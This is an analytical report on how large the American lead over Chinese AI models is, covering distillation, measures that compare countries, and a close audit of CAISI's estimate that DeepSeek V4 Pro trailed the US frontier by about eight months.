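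A rough calculation suggests that distilled data is a small share of all training data. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the exchanges would be less than 1% of that. Even a small share can matter a great deal, because developers use distilled data in post-training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, expected post-training to take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined training and research compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

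Another approach is to look for gaps in areas where the teacher model refuses to answer. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models with their outer safeguards off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking from them. This explanation fits the cyber scores, but Kimi K3's early results were also weak in mathematics, which is not among the fields that Anthropic says Fable 5 blocks. A model whose developer spent less effort on cyber and mathematics would have the same profile.

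Distillation does not affect the measurement of present capability. If Kimi K3 can attack a company network, it can do so whatever its developer trained it on, and a defender needs to know its score. Distillation does affect forecasts of how fast the developer would progress alone. A follower that is 7 points behind and gains 10 points a year needs 8.4 months to reach the frontier's present level, but if 4 of those 10 points come from a rival's outputs and the rival cuts off access, it needs 14 months. The backward-looking lag on the day of the cutoff is the same whether or not the follower relied on the rival.

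In October Anthropic said that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by about 90% to 99%. The Chinese models' later progress may not show how much they depended on Claude, because the distillers reportedly switched to OpenAI's models. A clean test would need every leading developer to close access at about the same time. Withholding a model also limits distillation, because distillers can't query it.

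### Comparing countries

A country's position depends on what the analyst counts. The score of its best model measures capability, but a single company's release can change it. The number of developers near the front shows whether the country's position would survive the failure of one company, though that number depends on the cutoff. On the Artificial Analysis index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, Kimi K3 scored 44 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36. A cutoff of 5 points behind the leader therefore includes neither Chinese developer, a cutoff of 10 includes one, and a cutoff of 20 includes both.

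Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). China's lead in this category partly reflects which companies choose to publish their weights. If Anthropic and OpenAI released the weights of their best models, China would immediately lose the lead, even though no one's ability to build models had changed.

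Other popular measures count AI inputs or adoption. Luong compares training runs and spending, and Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* gives the share of derivative models (those other people have adapted from a published model) on the sharing site Hugging Face.

| Measure | Kind | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model's score (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) | Capability | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
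| Largest training run listed for 2025 (Luong) | Input | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations (Qwen3-Max) |
| Large technology companies' capital spending, 2025 (Luong) | Input | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion |
| Electricity generated (Qian) | Input | About half of China's | About twice the US total |
| Derivative models on Hugging Face, by origin of the base model (Trivium China Podcast) | Adoption | Part of the remaining 30% | About 70% |

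Compute is used to develop the next model, and it also determines how many copies of the current one a country's companies can run. Estimates of the American advantage are uncertain. Luong notes that Bank of America put Chinese spending in 2025 at $98 billion, which would reduce the advantage from about nine times to less than four. Large advantages in compute also translate poorly into scores. Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, while Epoch AI put Chinese models only about seven months behind on average.

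The Hugging Face figure shows which models people build on when they want weights they can modify. It can't show how China compares with the United States in overall use, because it leaves out most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody can adapt a closed model and publish the result on Hugging Face.

Qian argues that Americans often mistake China's inputs and adoption for progress at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western internet. A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian is assessing whether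 these advantages would let China overtake the United States during an American slowdown, and she does not deny that they have economic value.

Luong argues that adoption is another path to leadership. Cheap open models spread through factories, logistics and robotics, where they generate data that American companies can't easily obtain and that may improve later models. American export controls restrict chips for training but do little about this process. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

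Qian and Luong could both be right, since a country can trail on frontier models and still gain more from the technology. They disagree about whether usage data turns into capability. Qian points out that raw data does not easily become the specialized data needed for post-training, while Luong says only that advantages "may compound". If Luong is right, Chinese models should gain most in robotics and manufacturing. General indexes such as the ECI would hardly register those gains, so they can't settle the disagreement.

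### Whose model is it?

Most comparisons assign a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. This method is simple, but research, people and hardware cross borders. Google DeepMind is based in London, yet analysts usually count Google's Gemini models as American. According to Qian, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

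Open weights also make it harder to assign a model to one organization or country. DeepSeek's R1 family includes smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, and the American company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese one. When a developer trains someone else's weights further, an evaluator should report the organization and country behind both the final model and the base model, because the first shows who can deliver a product and the second shows who can train a model from scratch.

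The evidence on other countries is thin. The last model from outside the United States and China that Cloutier and colleagues mention in their history is Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023. Other countries may have made progress that this history misses, because evaluators choose models that are already prominent. If nobody has tested a country's models, its gap is unknown and may not be large.

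### The lead as a limit on slowing down

These measurements matter for policy because some people treat the American lead as the time available for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which would otherwise pull ahead. On that reasoning, an eight-month lead allows twice the slowdown of a four-month lead. The relevant lead is between developers, including their unreleased models, and it depends on how fast the follower will move, which most published lags don't measure. For example, the think tank IAPS expected a Chinese model at Mythos's level by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. That is ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but a year after its staff began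 using it. Qian, who quotes Amodei's argument, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer.

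## Checking a published gap: DeepSeek V4 Pro

Anyone who wants to use the American lead as time for caution needs to know how long it is. On 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months. It published enough detail for outsiders to check most of the steps, from the choice of models to the conversion of the gap into months.

### The models and their scores

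CAISI tested V4 Pro, which *DeepSeek-V4* calls a preview version, on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI's results table also includes GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6. It omits GPT-5, although CAISI based the eight-month gap on its judgement that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.

The GPT-5.5 in the table may not be the version customers could use. Its May scores match, after rounding, its scores in CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, and CAISI switched off system-level safeguards for the July tests. The May evaluation doesn't mention safeguards.

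| Benchmark | Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
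| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

GPT-5.5's leads add up to 130 points, an average of 14.4 per benchmark. CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for 106 of those points, and the average lead on the other six benchmarks is 4.0.

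CAISI gives each domain equal weight. The average lead is then

(39 + 20.5 + 5.5 + 33 + 2) / 5 = 20.0

It rises because cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counts for a fifth of the total. This calculation in points is only an illustration, since CAISI applied its weights inside the IRT model that produced the scores of 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro.

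The small leads are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 leads on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience, OTIS-AIME and SMT by 1.3 to 2.4 standard errors, based on the standard errors in CAISI's July report. The three mathematics tests have 143 problems in total, and GPT-5.5's lead on them amounts to fewer than three problems. Its lead on PortBench, by contrast, is almost six standard errors.

### The three tests behind most of the gap

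Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, its test of rewriting command-line tools. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description, but its July report contains only a short one that doesn't give the number of tasks. V4 Pro's score of 43.8% has a standard error of 5.4 points, which implies at most about 85 independent tasks if CAISI calculated the error in the usual way.

The grading of PortBench is also unclear. The caption of the May results table describes every score as a percentage of tasks solved, but according to the July report, a PortBench score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, so a model gets credit for a partly working program. The IRT model that CAISI describes only handles answers marked correct or incorrect, and CAISI doesn't explain how it included partial credit.

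The ARC-AGI-2 tasks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI. They are "semi-private", meaning a few outside companies may have seen them. ARC Prize sends them to developers' services when it tests frontier models. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, so this test did not expose the tasks to DeepSeek.

CAISI ran the test and calculated the score itself, using a formula that differs from the official one, so its 46% for V4 Pro isn't strictly comparable with ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that a July update of DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model scored 61.4% at maximum effort, close to the 63% that CAISI measured for Opus 4.6. The difference in formulas is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap between the two DeepSeek models. Either DeepSeek improved quickly on these puzzles in three months, or CAISI's setup understated what V4 Pro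 could do, and ARC Prize's result isn't enough to tell which.

CAISI's July report calls the hacking benchmark public. CAISI attributes V4 Pro's weaker results to a suite that includes "non-public benchmarks", but it lists only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as held out. The hacking benchmark's 285 challenges come from pwn.college, a platform at Arizona State University whose *CTF Archive* of past competition problems is open source. An outsider can download the challenges, though neither CAISI report lists the 285 it chose. Contamination is a greater worry here than secrecy, because any of the models may have trained on published solutions, and the scores alone don't show which did.

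CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the challenges. It does not say how many it used, how it chose them or why it didn't use them all. If the choice was random, the size of the subset matters little because the gap is so large. Even with only 50 attempts, the standard error of V4 Pro's score would be about 6.6 points, and GPT-5.5's lead would be more than five times the standard error of the difference. If V4 Pro attempted mostly easy or mostly hard challenges, the estimate depends on how well the IRT model corrects for that.

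### Settings, harness and budget

CAISI disclosed more about its settings than about its tasks. To check its setup of V4 Pro, it reran GPQA Diamond and scored 90.4%; *DeepSeek-V4* reports 90.1%. CAISI doesn't state the precision at which it stored the weights, but compression is a smaller risk here than with many models because DeepSeek trained V4 Pro to work with a large part of its weights stored in four bits each.

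Both organizations ran SWE-bench Verified, which tests tool calls, unlike GPQA Diamond. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 73.6%, 7.0 points below the 80.6% that DeepSeek reported. For Opus 4.6, CAISI's 79% was only about 2 points below the figure in DeepSeek's table. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be low, but the shortfall was more than three times as large for V4 Pro. The two models are level in DeepSeek's table, but Opus 4.6 leads by 5 points in CAISI's results.

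Correcting this would barely change the overall result. If V4 Pro had matched GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the average lead across the five domains would be 19.3 points instead of 20.0. A more serious concern is that the same harness may also have lowered V4 Pro's scores on PortBench and the hacking challenges, because no outside score exists for either.

The token limit could have had a similar effect. CAISI limited each task to 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, counting output in full, new input at 23% and all input at a further 2%. DeepSeek's own harness allowed 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens. If the context grew steadily to that size over 500 steps, the model would read 128 million tokens in total, or about 2.6 million weighted tokens before counting output. Most runs would end much sooner, but CAISI's limits rule out the longest runs that DeepSeek allowed. CAISI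 did not report how many runs reached the limit.

In May, CAISI described FrontierScience as a mix of olympiad problems and open-ended research problems, but didn't mention that it had run only the olympiad part. The July report says so, and adds that a model graded the answers, but doesn't name that model.

### DeepSeek's own tests

CAISI says that, by DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The data support this. The main comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* covers 22 benchmarks. On the 20 with percentage scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, V4 Pro is ahead by an average of 1.0 point. On the 15 with percentage scores for both V4 Pro and GPT-5.4, it is behind by an average of 0.1 points.

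DeepSeek drew a more modest conclusion from the same results, putting V4 Pro three to six months behind on reasoning. A commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations found that range broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. On 30 programming tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, V4 Pro passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old, passed 70%. The real disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's estimate of eight.

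DeepSeek's 22 benchmarks cover factual knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and agents. They omit hacking and abstract puzzles, the two domains where V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 furthest in CAISI's tests. But they include Apex, a very hard mathematics test on which GPT-5.4 scored 54.1% and V4 Pro 38.3%, so DeepSeek didn't publish only flattering results.

### Can the evaluator be trusted?

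CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In NIST's press release for CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder wrote in its coverage of the May evaluation that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

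CAISI says that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. This would rule out the most obvious kind of manipulation, but CAISI gives no date for the commitment and no earlier public list to check it against. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on eight benchmarks. Only four of those are among the nine used for V4 Pro, and all three tests that produced the large gaps are new.

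CAISI had a good reason to change the suite. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking had scored 89.8% and 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test it dropped, so that test could no longer separate them. Replacing such tests with harder ones tends to widen the measured gap whatever the evaluator's motives. The hacking gap also predates the new tests. In the November evaluation, GPT-5 beat Kimi K2 Thinking by 15 points on one older cyber benchmark and by 33.5 on the other.

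CAISI's other replies are better supported. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, and a third party owns one of the decisive tests. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheap for its ability, although seven months earlier it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one. If CAISI had been reporting selectively to favour American companies, it would probably have left out the V4 Pro finding.

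DeepSeek doesn't seem to have replied to CAISI in public. It did commission Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of the August version of the model. Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that its fee did not depend on them. The evaluation is about safety and covers a later version, so it doesn't test the eight-month estimate.

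Nobody outside CAISI can rerun its whole suite, because PortBench is private, so the closest thing to a replication is a test of V4 Pro on other tasks. On its index in April, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed V4 Pro 10 points above DeepSeek's previous model and just behind Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model. This supports CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was strong among Chinese models. But CAISI called it only the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which doesn't mean it was the best one available.

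### The cost comparison

To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 Pro. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, without saying what counted as significant. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. On CAISI's scale the two models' scores, 749 and 800, are too close to tell apart given their error bars.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. These figures cover only the tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the money spent on failures. On the hacking challenges, where each model scored 32%, the comparison therefore leaves out at least two-thirds of the tasks. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its method could not handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

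Filtering by price per token may have removed a suitable rival, because a model with expensive tokens can still be cheaper per task if it needs fewer of them. V4 Pro's output, for example, cost less per token than GPT-5.4 mini's, at $3.48 per million tokens against $4.50. On a short question with a long answer, where output makes up nearly all of the bill, V4 Pro would have to write about 1.8 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 mini to cost 41% more.

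The comparison went out of date within weeks. The South China Morning Post reported a 75% cut in V4 Pro's prices for cached input and for output, which fell to $0.87 per million tokens. If the price of new input also fell by 75%, V4 Pro would be 65% to 88% cheaper on all seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini at its May prices. Running the Artificial Analysis index cost $268 with V4 Pro and about 12 times as much with GPT-5.5, which is more capable.

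### Which claims survive

Good evidence supports the claim that V4 Pro trailed the best American models by a wide margin on hacking, long programming tasks and abstract puzzles. On each of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 33 to 39 points and Opus 4.6 led it by 14 to 17. Plausible errors in the harness or the estimated hacking score could shrink these gaps but would probably not remove them. The UK's AISI also found that V4 Pro trailed closed models on AISI's own hacking tasks.

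Near parity on mathematics and GPQA Diamond is equally well supported, but it is weak evidence about ability because these tests are nearly saturated.

The eight-month gap is less certain because it depends on how much weight each kind of test gets. The table shows the gap when CAISI's own scores are weighted differently. A negative number means V4 Pro is ahead.

| Weighting | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro |
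|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Four domains equally, without ARC-AGI-2 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Six benchmarks, without the three large gaps | 4.0 | −0.7 |

On the six benchmarks in the last row, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older. CAISI's own scores on those six agree with DeepSeek's results, and most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the other three tests. Chance explains much less of the difference. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 on CAISI's scale, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and V4 Pro's error margin of 28 points would equal about two weeks.

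The match with GPT-5 is also hard to verify. In December, CAISI published GPT-5's scores on four of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro beats GPT-5 on all four.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (published December 2025) | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 73.6% | 10.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97.1% | 5.2 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 95.7% | 3.9 |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 90.4% | 3.5 |

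CAISI may have tested GPT-5 again under newer settings and gotten higher scores. Otherwise, V4 Pro could match GPT-5 overall only if it did relatively worse on the remaining tests, and the results table doesn't show which ones. The IRT fit also includes 16 benchmarks, seven more than the table lists, so part of the match may depend on tests V4 Pro never took.

CAISI also calculated the gap between trend lines through each country's best models and again got roughly eight months. This agreement gives some support to the method of counting months, but both figures come from the same scores and weights. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months on average is better support for the eight-month figure because it uses other benchmarks, though it describes a typical Chinese model since 2023, not V4 Pro. The Decoder interprets CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but CAISI does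 not claim this in its text.

An accurate headline would be that V4 Pro was about eight months behind if hacking and abstract reasoning each count as much as all of mathematics. A company that wants a model for science questions could reasonably treat it as two or three months behind, and a government worried about cyberattacks should look only at the hacking results.
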